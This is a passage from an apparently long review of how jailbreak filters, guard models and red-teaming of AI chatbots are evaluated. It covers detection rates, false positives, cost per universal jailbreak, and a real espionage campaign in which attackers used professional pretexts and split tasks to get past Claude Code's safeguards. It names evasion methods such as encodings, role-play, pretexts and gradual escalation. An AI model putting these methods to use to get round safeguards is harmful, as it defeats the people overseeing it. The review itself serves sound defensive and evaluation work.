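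One remedy is to have the filter read the whole conversation. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security company Zscaler trained a small detector on about 99,000 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. A much larger Llama model that read only the last four turns caught 36% of the jailbreaks.

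Most of that gap must have a cause other than short memory, probably the detector's training, because the same Llama model caught only 37% to 47% even when it examined full conversations. A more useful comparison is with a version of the Zscaler detector that averaged the turns and ignored how they related to each other. It caught 76%, so analyzing those relations added about 16 percentage points.

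The training and test conversations covered similar kinds of attack, and both sets were partly synthetic, so the detector may do worse on an unfamiliar method. The 2.8% false positive rate is also high for a popular chatbot, where nearly all conversations are harmless. The detector reads one conversation at a time, so it would miss an attacker who splits a request across several, an attack that Li and colleagues also describe.

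Hagendorff and colleagues tried a simpler defense. They added a fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the model to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had sought harmful content. With the reminder, only 5 of 900 attacking messages got a reply with the highest harm score. They did not determine how much the reminder would reduce the model's helpfulness to users who weren't attacking it.

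### Novelists, teachers and security staff

Harmless lessons can resemble escalating attacks because both start with the basics and become more specific. When Hu and colleagues removed the part of their detector that looks back at individual words, it relied on the overall pattern of the conversation, and false positives rose from 2.8% to 5.1%. They report that harmless instructional conversations triggered it.

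The same difficulty is sharper in security work. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI tests models for its clients. According to the paper, the people who ask for security help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. A port scanner, which finds open ports on a network, is as useful to a defender who wants to close them as to an attacker.

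Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. In their September 2026 test of six models on 1,849 prompts, the worst, an open model, gave harmful answers to 44% of the prompts, while the two best did so for under 1%. To test for over-refusal as well, the company writes four versions of a prompt on the same topic and checks that a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

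For fiction, the evidence is thinner. The poetry and story experiments counted harmful replies, not disappointed novelists.

Judging the response avoids some guesswork about the user's motives. A scene in which the retired baker's grandson burns his first loaf is harmless no matter who asked for it, while a scene that gives weights and oven temperatures is a recipe. Oathout and colleagues score the response by how much a user would still have to supply before causing harm. They score the request separately, before reading the response, based on what the user actually asked for and ignoring any cover story.

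Filtering by the response alone works less well when the same answer can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Oathout and colleagues treat a working scanner as a medium-level problem if the user wanted to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user named a target. A filter that reads only the response can't distinguish these cases, because the scanner is the same in both.

Even a recipe can be hard to grade. In the main persuasion study, the automated judge's ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of human raters on the 70 conversations that people checked, which is good agreement but some way from perfect. None of these experiments compared an input filter with an output filter on the same stories, so the case for judging the output rests mostly on argument. Hagendorff and colleagues worry that output filtering would cost too much and slow down replies. This objection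 is weaker now that Anthropic puts the added compute cost of its probe-based system at roughly 1%.

### Attackers who posed as security testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a professional pretext that worked in a real attack. In September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to target about 30 organizations, a handful of which the group broke into. Its members had told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Their software also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

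Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though it sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. Here, too, the pattern of sustained activity across many requests eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

One case is enough to prove that a false professional identity can help real attackers get past a major developer's safeguards, but not to establish how often this happens. Anthropic doesn't report how many attackers tried a similar story and failed, and it can't count those it never noticed. Without a controlled experiment, nobody can separate the effect of the pretext from that of splitting up the work. The account also comes from the company whose model and monitoring are in question, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

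A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. By then, this way of running attacks had spread to every class of attacker that the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it concerned illicit copying of a model's abilities. Stronger safeguards may explain this, or Anthropic may not have caught other attackers who used those models.

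## Tests of keyword filters and guard models on their own

Testing a filter by itself can show whether it fails and how often, because the tester chooses every message and records every decision. A real attack seldom shows which safeguard failed or how often it would fail again.

### What word lists miss, and what they block

A keyword filter can look perfect in a small test but miss most attacks in a wider one. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, protected a mock chatbot with a filter of eight search patterns for well-known jailbreak phrases. An automated security scanner recorded 12 jailbreak findings without the filter and none with it, but all 12 came from six attack prompts. The filter blocked four of a wider set of 20 jailbreak templates, and five of 100 paraphrases of those templates written by a language model.

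The paraphrases were bound to get past the filter, because the model that wrote them was instructed to avoid the original trigger words. The result of four out of 20 is stronger evidence against the filter, since nobody had reworded those templates to evade it.

Plain harmful requests can also contain none of the listed words. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) reports that keyword-only detection rules matched none of 50 harmful requests from a standard collection. Adding more flexible search patterns raised the number of matches to about 30, but it fell to 15 in real monitoring software because the software handled some patterns differently.

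A much larger test concerns hate speech rather than jailbreaks. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent over 107,000 messages to AutoMod, the chat moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch. AutoMod uses machine learning, but it behaved much like a keyword filter. At its strictest setting, it caught 22% of the hateful messages. The researchers then took 110 offensive messages that it had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the names of groups with slurs, after which AutoMod caught all 110.

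The same reliance on words led AutoMod to block harmless messages. Twitch's rules allow empowering uses of sensitive terms, so Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write educational and empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of them at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These sentences were meant to be difficult, but even across the main datasets AutoMod wrongly blocked about 16% of harmless messages, which is still a lot for a chat room.

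*Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services make similar mistakes, flagging replies that argue against hate speech and neutral statements that name a group.

A word list may do less damage on ordinary chatbot requests. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) studies a game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Defenses that checked prompts for forbidden strings wrongly blocked about an additional 2% of ordinary prompts compared with defenses that didn't. That is far better than AutoMod's record, but an operator with a million harmless requests a day would turn away about 20,000 more of them.

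### Where a word list still helps

The best argument for keyword filters is that they take almost no computation to run. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) uses one as the first of several layers protecting an AI agent's stored notes, and acknowledges that it "catches only the naive attacker". Stopping those attackers early saves computation in the later layers. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for NVIDIA's video-generating models, in which a list of explicit words rejects the crudest prompts and a guard model handles prompts whose meaning is harder to judge.

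This works only if every message that passes the word list still goes to the guard model. *RIPA* (2026) tests a filter for robots that take instructions from a language model. The filter's first stage looks for keywords and other suspicious patterns. The filter stopped every attack that matched a known pattern, but 10.2% of disguised attacks got past it. A match is a decent reason to block a message or look at it more closely, but a message may still be an attack even if nothing matched.

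Word lists work better in narrow applications than in general chatbots, because users of narrow applications say a limited range of things. The robot filter blocked none of 20 harmless navigation commands, but that sample is too small to establish a low false positive rate.

Exact matching also makes sense when the operator knows which string to look for. For example, a developer can hide a random "canary word" in a model's instructions and search the replies for it. If the word appears, the instructions have leaked. But *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) found that the canary checks in two open-source tools were ineffective as implemented, and proposed improvements to both.

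### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Guard models did badly on encoded prompts in tests by Wu and colleagues, and on African languages in tests by Azime and colleagues.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from published collections and 145 new. The best guard overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young reports that every guard did worse on the new prompts, and suggests that some had been trained on the published ones, a problem known as contamination.

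Part of the drop comes from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in each set. The published set includes 500 ordinary, harmless chats, while the new set has only ten harmless prompts. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore makes hundreds of correct decisions on the published prompts and almost none on the new ones. Young's totals are enough to estimate the results for harmful prompts alone, but only as ranges, because the estimates depend on how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard let through.

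| Guard | All prompts, published → new (%) | Harmful prompts only, published → new (%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 → 33.8 | 90–91 → 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 → 41.5 | 83–85 → 37–44 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 → 49.7 | 49–51 → 46–53 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 → 29.7 | 32–34 → 24–32 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 → 24.8 | 21–22 → 19–27 |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall almost disappears, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups. The falls for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real and still need explaining.

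Contamination could explain these results, but a simpler possible explanation is that the new prompts were subtler. The published JailbreakBench prompts mostly ask for something harmful outright, while more than half of the new prompts use a professional pretext, such as academic research or a company's security test. Across all ten guard models, the error rate was 97% on prompts with a business pretext and 77% on those with a research pretext.

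The published prompts also varied in difficulty. The guards' combined error rate was between 9% and 28% on the JailbreakBench categories, but over 50% on two collections of older jailbreaks. Those older collections had at least as much time to end up in training data, so if memorization were the main influence, the guards should have done well on them. This favors subtlety as the explanation for most guards, but the evidence is weaker for Qwen3Guard, which also did well on the older jailbreaks and may have been trained on them.

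Some of the new prompts were so subtle that they were barely harmful. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another gives a death in the family as the reason for a late refund request. Most products should answer the first, and a guard trained to detect violence and crime shouldn't be expected to block the second. Young still counts most of the guards' approvals in these categories as missed harmful prompts. The people who labeled the new prompts agreed very well, but their agreement doesn't make the labels a fair test of a guard with a different policy. *Safety-Flag* (2026) similarly found that guards can miss more harmful text in categories their documentation doesn't cover.

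A cleaner test of contamination would compare published requests with new ones that are equally blunt, but Young's new set has only ten blunt, dangerous requests, too few for that comparison. The whole set of 145 has a margin of error of about eight points, which is small compared with Qwen3Guard's fall but large enough to make the ranking of several other guards uncertain. Young also wrote prompts in styles that he expected to succeed, so the 33.8% doesn't estimate how well Qwen3Guard would do against typical attackers.

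Operators need a guard with a high score on new prompts and a low false positive rate. Young recommends judging guards mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. Taken literally, this is bad advice, because a guard that guessed at random would lose none. Following it would put Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B first, although Granite classified about half of the new prompts correctly and wrongly blocked about a third of the harmless prompts in the full test.

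The audit also found that two guards sometimes gave a conversational answer to the prompt and no verdict. This happened in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's guard and 11.1% from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Young considers this especially dangerous because some of the answers were harmful. Normally, though, a program reads the guard's output and the user never sees it, so the practical danger depends on what that program does when it can't find a verdict. If it treats the prompt as safe, a harmful prompt that triggers this failure will get through.

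### Six filters and ten known attacks

Xin and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion about filters in a study published in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They paired each of 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they matched a request for bomb-making instructions with one about the history of bomb technology. They then ran ten published attacks on seven models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, and tested six filters. Five filters checked both the prompts and the responses, and the sixth checked only the prompts.

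The attacks cover most of the known types. In some, a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers. Others search automatically for wording that works, split the request into pieces, hide it in code or nested stories, or escalate over several messages.

Before trying the attacks, Xin and colleagues measured how well each filter separated the plain harmful requests from their harmless counterparts. The figures are percentages.

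| Filter | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 94 | 77 | 5 |
| LlamaGuard | 94 | 96 | 6 |
| PromptGuard | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| InjecGuard | 87 | 46 | 6 |
| GradSafe | 89 | 98 | 12 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 88 | 99 | 14 |

PromptGuard flagged everything. Unlike the rest, GradSafe examines how a model's weights would change if it learned to comply with the prompt. o3 is a general reasoning model that the researchers used as a judge.

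Precision would probably be lower in use than in these tests, because half of the test requests were harmful. If only 1% were, LlamaGuard's precision would fall from 94% to about 14%. *SITO* (2026) makes the same adjustment for a commercial moderation service. If 1% of messages were harmful, between 18% and 36% of the service's flags would be correct in the three categories where it raised any false alarms. The harmless test messages in that study resembled harmful ones, so precision would probably be higher on ordinary traffic.

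The next table shows the share of attacks on GPT-4o that each filter failed to flag at any stage. It leaves out PromptGuard and one attack that got nothing harmful from GPT-4o even without filters.

| Attack | OpenAI's service | LlamaGuard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a model rewrites the request) | 50 | 48 | 49 | 47 | 4 |
| TAP (the same, trying several branches) | 35 | 28 | 63 | 21 | 2 |
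| DrAttack (splits the request) | 50 | 17 | 46 | 90 | 3 |
| CodeChameleon (hides it in code) | 41 | 13 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 26 | 13 | 27 | 85 | 0 |
| ReNeLLM (rewrites it inside another task) | 39 | 3 | 5 | 97 | 1 |
| Crescendo (gradual escalation) | 23 | 4 | 48 | 3 | 1 |

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every technique can be detected by at least one filter. Including PromptGuard would make this true of any technique, because it flags everything. The o3 results are better evidence for the claim. o3 missed at most 4% of these attacks, although it also flagged 14% of the harmless requests, took about seven seconds per exchange, and cost about a cent per exchange.

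These figures overstate what an attacker would gain, because they include attempts that GPT-4o refused or answered harmlessly. DeepInception evaded OpenAI's moderation service in 26% of attempts but got harmful content from GPT-4o in only 5%.

### Combining filters

The two studies conflict much less than their headline results suggest. Young tested each guard alone and showed it only the prompts, many of which used pretexts that were rare in earlier collections. Xin and colleagues used published attacks, gave most filters the response as well as the prompt, and counted a technique as detectable if any one filter caught it. Individually, most of their filters missed many attacks.

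The attacks in these tests also weren't designed to evade the filters. PAIR rewrites its prompts based on the model's replies, but nothing in that process steered it away from wording that LlamaGuard would flag. In 2025, researchers who tailored their attacks to each defense repeatedly broke defenses that had scored well on fixed test sets, according to Alotaibi and Ahmed's review of that work.

There is still a good case for using more than one filter. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a perplexity filter reduced the success of an attack that relies on machine-optimized gibberish from 79% to under 1% on one open model, but did nothing about another attack, which succeeded 83% of the time. Prompt Guard stopped the second attack completely, yet the first still succeeded 36% of the time. Together they would stop nearly all of both. Neither helped against ReNeLLM, which succeeded about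 60% of the time with or without them. (Prompt Guard evidently didn't flag everything here, so its version or settings probably differed from those in Xin and colleagues' study.)

The price is that a harmless request must now get past every filter. If an operator used all of Xin and colleagues' filters except PromptGuard and blocked whatever any of them flagged, the share of harmless requests that survived would be

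0.95 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.88 × 0.86 ≈ 0.635

The system would therefore block about 36% of harmless requests, although no single filter blocks more than 14%. The 36% figure assumes that one filter's mistake on a harmless request doesn't change the chance of another filter blocking it too. That's doubtful, because the word "bomb" in a history question could mislead several filters at once. The total could range from 14%, if the filters' mistakes overlapped as much as possible, to 43%, if they never overlapped.

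Those harmless requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so everyday traffic should produce fewer false alarms. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard wrongly rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%, even though more than half came from a collection designed to provoke false alarms. Five independent filters with that rate would together block about 9% of harmless prompts.

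Safeguards can do worse in combination than their separate results suggest, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack of seven did on harmless requests. Some safeguards change the prompt or how the model generates its answer, so a harmless request can fail in the full stack for reasons that don't arise when each safeguard runs alone.

Independence matters for missed attacks too, where assuming it makes a system look safer. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss the same attack 1% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula, in which *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

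both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With a correlation of 0.5, both filters miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second filter still helps, but it cuts the misses by about half instead of nine-tenths.

Adding a safeguard may barely help. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked an unprotected open model with fluent prompts, 74% of the attacks succeeded. When they added one safeguard at a time and tailored the prompts to it, the success rate was 3% with the guard model and between 65% and 75% with each of the other six. An operator who installed all seven would get most of the protection from the guard model, but any of the seven could annoy users.

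The results for both defenses depended on the attack. When a language model rewrote its own attack prompts, it succeeded against the guard 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the earlier attack, and needed far fewer attempts. The filter that measures prompt predictability blocked every prompt with a machine-generated suffix but none of the 100 fluent ones.

### Who refused?

When a protected chatbot declines a request, either the guard blocked it or the model refused it. In most published results, both count as successes for the guard. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) shows how misleading this can be.

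Separating them is easy for anyone who runs the test. A guard that blocks a prompt returns a fixed message, and the model never sees the prompt. The tester can therefore count exact copies of that message as the guard's blocks, have a judge count the model's own refusals among the remaining replies, and calculate:

guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

If the guard blocks 28 of 100 prompts and the model refuses 34 of the other 72, the guard's share is 28/62, or 45%.

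Zhang and colleagues placed WildGuard, a text-only guard model, in front of two models that accept text and images. They kept the guard, the models and the harmful requests the same, and changed only what the guard could read. Results are given per 100 prompts.

| What the guard read | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
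| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two situations can occur in a real product. The third requires the attacker's original wording, which an operator never receives, but it can easily occur in a test. The reference code for one defense has a single prompt field, so it can't keep what the attacker sent separate from the plain request that the benchmark records. When Zhang and colleagues gave this defense only the encoded prompt, its largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3 and was no longer statistically significant.

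WildGuard blocked all 100 requests when they arrived as text but none when the same words arrived in an image. It also blocked none of the harmless images. The images never reached it, so these results are weak evidence of how well it judges requests. A second guard that could read images blocked 99 of 100 requests in either form.

The total number of refusals can make a system look safe without showing how many came from its guard. On one model, the system with an image-reading guard refused all 100 harmful image requests, and the guard produced 99 of those refusals. The system with a text-only guard refused 91 of the same requests, but its guard produced none of the refusals.

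A guard's share of the refusals can overstate how much harm it prevents, because the guard acts first and gets credit for blocking requests that the model would have refused anyway. To find out what the guard adds, a tester has to run the same attacks without it. Zhang and colleagues did this with Pixtral 12B, a model that readily answered harmful requests in images. Attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the one guard that could read images. Even an excellent guard would have prevented little harm on a model that already refused nearly everything.

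Miscounting can also hide the model's own refusals. Maiorano put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the eight-pattern keyword filter, found exactly the same block rates as with the mock chatbot, and concluded that Gemini's safety training had added nothing measurable. But the test counted a reply as blocked only if it contained the filter's stock refusal phrase or an error code, so it would have recorded a refusal in Gemini's own words as a successful attack.

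*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a November study of a commercial filter, avoids part of this problem by recording whether each prompt was answered, refused by the model, blocked on the way in or blocked on the way out. It covers 250 harmless prompts as well as 720 harmful ones, so it can trace each false alarm to its source. However, it identifies the model's refusals by searching for 14 stock phrases. This method can miss politely worded refusals for the same reason that keyword filters miss politely worded attacks.

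## Red-teaming of deployed systems by people and by automated search

Someone who attacks a deployed chatbot faces all its safeguards at once, and the developer may change them from one day to the next. This makes tests of live systems harder to interpret than tests of single filters, but closer to the conditions a real attacker would face.

### An afternoon of manual red-teaming

Suppose the operator who forbids bread recipes hires a tester for an afternoon to get one from the chatbot. The tester asks directly, and the chatbot refuses. They claim to be a baker, then try a story about a grandmother, then notice that the chatbot will talk freely about yeast and build on that. After two hours they have a recipe, and they send the operator a screenshot.

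The tester's strength is adapting each message to what the last reply revealed. A single recipe also proves that the chatbot can give one. But if the afternoon had ended without a recipe, the operator would have learned very little. The tester might never have tried Base64 or Welsh, or might have tried each only once. Nobody could tell without notes on what the tester tried, how often, on which version of the system, and what would have counted as success.

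Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed earlier red-teaming exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They found that the exercises varied widely in purpose, methods and reporting, and that their purpose was often vague.

The number of hours spent on red-teaming doesn't show what was tested. An OpenAI spokesperson said that red-teaming for GPT-5 took about 5,000 hours, according to SC Media, yet at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken the model. Both could easily be true, since the testers might have spent most of their time on biology while the outside researchers asked about something else. Who does the testing also matters, as shown by the wide gaps among Marx and Dunaiski's native-speaking testers.

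### How long an expert needs

The best evidence for using skilled people comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, often before release. Its testers record how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that extracted answers about biological misuse from the older system. The newer one required a new jailbreak and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Even so, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

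In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) shows how much the time needed to jailbreak a model depends on the request. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. This partly explains why a company can report strong safeguards while social media is full of successful jailbreaks.

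More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, scores on the GPQA science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute attributes improved robustness mainly to companies' effort on safeguards, including extra classifiers and faster fixes for the jailbreaks that testers find.

Attack time is a "pretty rough metric", as Davies puts it, because it depends on the expert, what they already know, and luck. Experts also improve their methods, so if the institute takes 7 hours to break both this year's model and next year's, the newer safeguards may be considerably stronger. The 40-fold increase is probably too large to be luck, but it concerns two systems and one heavily defended subject.

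### Bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers with a larger group. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. To win up to $15,000, a participant had to find one jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody did.

The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more permissive version to the public for about a week, and 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels of questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The most effective methods included encodings, role-play and harmless substitutes for forbidden words. The prototype's clean record was therefore a poor guide to how a usable version would perform.

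The 2026 successor, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, needs less compute and refuses fewer harmless questions, yet it resisted red-teamers better. They made about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that a safeguard can resist skilled people for a long time without refusing everything. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how the red-teamers divided their time among kinds of attack, since similar attacks would test much less than varied ones in the same number of hours.

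### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a test that records exactly what it tried. Timm and colleagues sorted their 67 building blocks by the job each does in an attack:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request. They include role-play and documents for the model to complete.
- 21 augmentations support a strategy, for instance by giving the model a persona or claiming authority.
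- 17 transformations change the form of the text, by encoding it or turning it into an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the tester sends after the model's reply.

The researchers rewrote most of the ideas they took from public sources because developers tend to patch the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks.

A computer assembled 1,000 attacks by choosing the supporting parts at random. One experienced red-teamer specified another 500, using the combinations they expected to work. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly, so the red-teamer could not use a favorite strategy for all 500 attacks.

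There were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests whose content was dangerous regardless of why the user asked, and subject experts reviewed these. The other half stated a harmful aim more plainly.

Running every attack on every request against four models would have taken about 2.2 million attempts, so the researchers screened the attacks in stages:

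1. They tried each attack on 8 requests per domain. It went forward for that model and domain if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests, and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 75%, or 54 requests, counted as a universal jailbreak.

This saves a lot of money and should lose few good attacks, since an attack that works 75% of the time would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

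The threshold is demanding because a serious attacker needs help repeatedly. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol that a cyberattack may require dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will make slow progress.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
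|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had none. Expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain.

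The researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times with no jailbreak. Grok complied at least once with 15 of them, and the other three models each complied with at most one. The attacks therefore caused most of the compliance, and all four models would have looked fairly safe in an ordinary refusal test.

### What the expert added

On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert repeatedly used a small set of parts that raised the success rate, and left out others that did nothing or made attacks worse.

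Many of the 385 successful jailbreaks for Grok share the same parts, so they don't represent 385 separate weaknesses. But the expert wrote roughly 22 attacks for each core strategy, so 385 successes must involve at least 18 of the 23 strategies. A developer couldn't fix this by training the model to refuse one type of story.

Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made attacks more effective against weak points that random search had already exposed. They ranked the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains by average attack success rate, once for random attacks and once for the expert's. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical.

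That conclusion holds for this experiment but shouldn't be extended to experts in general. FAR.AI's test involved only one expert, who had to use the same 67 parts as the computer, in the same structure, and couldn't change an attack after seeing a reply. The UK institute's experts, by contrast, invent new techniques and adapt them as they go.

The comparison shows that an operator can have both skilled testing and thorough records. The even split across strategies forced the red-teamer to cover types of attack they might otherwise have skipped, and the log includes attacks that failed as well as those that worked. Ad hoc testing usually lacks that coverage and those records, however good the testers are.

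### What $58 buys

The $58 figure for Grok is the total spent on random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks the search found. It applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so it leaves out the work of building one.

The launch post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates this result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. The figure counts any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and no attack was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

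An average is also a strange price for someone who needs only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore model an attacker who tries attacks in random order, tests each on 8 requests, and continues only if at least half succeed. To be reasonably sure that a survivor is universal, the attacker needs 103 requests in total. If *s* is the share of attacks that pass the first check, the average number of requests per attack is

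8 + *s* × (103 − 8)

If 10% pass, that comes to 17.5 requests, while an attacker who skipped the check would use all 103 every time. The full estimate multiplies the number of requests by the price per request and the expected number of attacks the attacker must try, then adds a correction for successful attacks that are near-copies of each other.

The individual dollar figures depend heavily on the method used to estimate them. For Grok's cyber domain, the simple average is $24 and the model's estimate is $206. The ranking is much safer to quote, because Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini at every setting the researchers tried, and both were far cheaper than the other two.

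The next table shows the modelled cost alongside the share of plain harmful requests that each company's system blocked before the model wrote anything. Each share is an average across the two sets of requests.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Cost to jailbreak | Grok 4.5: blocked | Cost to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 99% | Over $14,200 | 82% | Over $14,200 |
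| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Biology is the only domain in which both systems blocked most requests before they reached the model, and the only one in which neither had a universal jailbreak. A strong external filter probably helped, but companies also train their models most heavily on biology, and ten cells are too few to separate the two effects. A partial filter did little for Grok, which blocked 39% of plain chemical requests but was cheapest to jailbreak in that domain.

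A system can resist universal jailbreaks without blocking most harmful requests before the model runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked only about 1% of the plain chemical requests at that stage and still had no universal jailbreak. Claude Fable 5's system blocked 100% of the requests in all five domains, but the test included no harmless requests, so it can't show how often the same filter would block legitimate users such as chemistry students.

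### The judge's misses

Three automated evaluators, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, scored each reply. One rated how fully the reply complied, and another rated whether it addressed the actual request. Both scores had to be at least 0.75 out of 1. The third checked the reply against a list of harmful details, and the reply had to contain at least half of them.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team produced the 600 human labels used to check this judge. When two people labelled the same reply, they agreed well (0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The judge matched the human labels 89% of the time. It missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall, but the rate varied widely by domain, from 11% in cyber to 33% in biology.

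Those rates slightly flatter the judge. Its miss rate was 28.5% on the first round of labels. The researchers then relabelled the 84 replies where the judge and the humans had disagreed, without showing the reviewers either verdict, and reversed 18 of the human labels. The check was sensible, but they didn't recheck the replies where both had agreed, so relabelling could only improve the judge's measured accuracy.

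If the judge missed 23.6% of successes at random, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology, even an attack that always worked would score about 67%, so, taken at face value, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks would be almost meaningless.

For Grok and Gemini, the researchers deliberately sampled as many apparent failures as apparent successes. An attack that nearly always works produces few apparent failures, so few of its successes can have been mislabeled as failures, and its real miss rate should be lower than in this sample. The same judge also confirmed ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, which shows that its standard could be met. Still, the true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher than the published ones.

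Misses look like a smaller concern for the stronger models. In the final human labels, none of 200 random replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a successful jailbreak. However, these are earlier versions than those at the top of the leaderboard, and the labellers weren't chemists or biologists, so they judged whether an answer was specific and usable, not whether it was correct.

### No jailbreaks, and several

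FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for the model in the cyber domain in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

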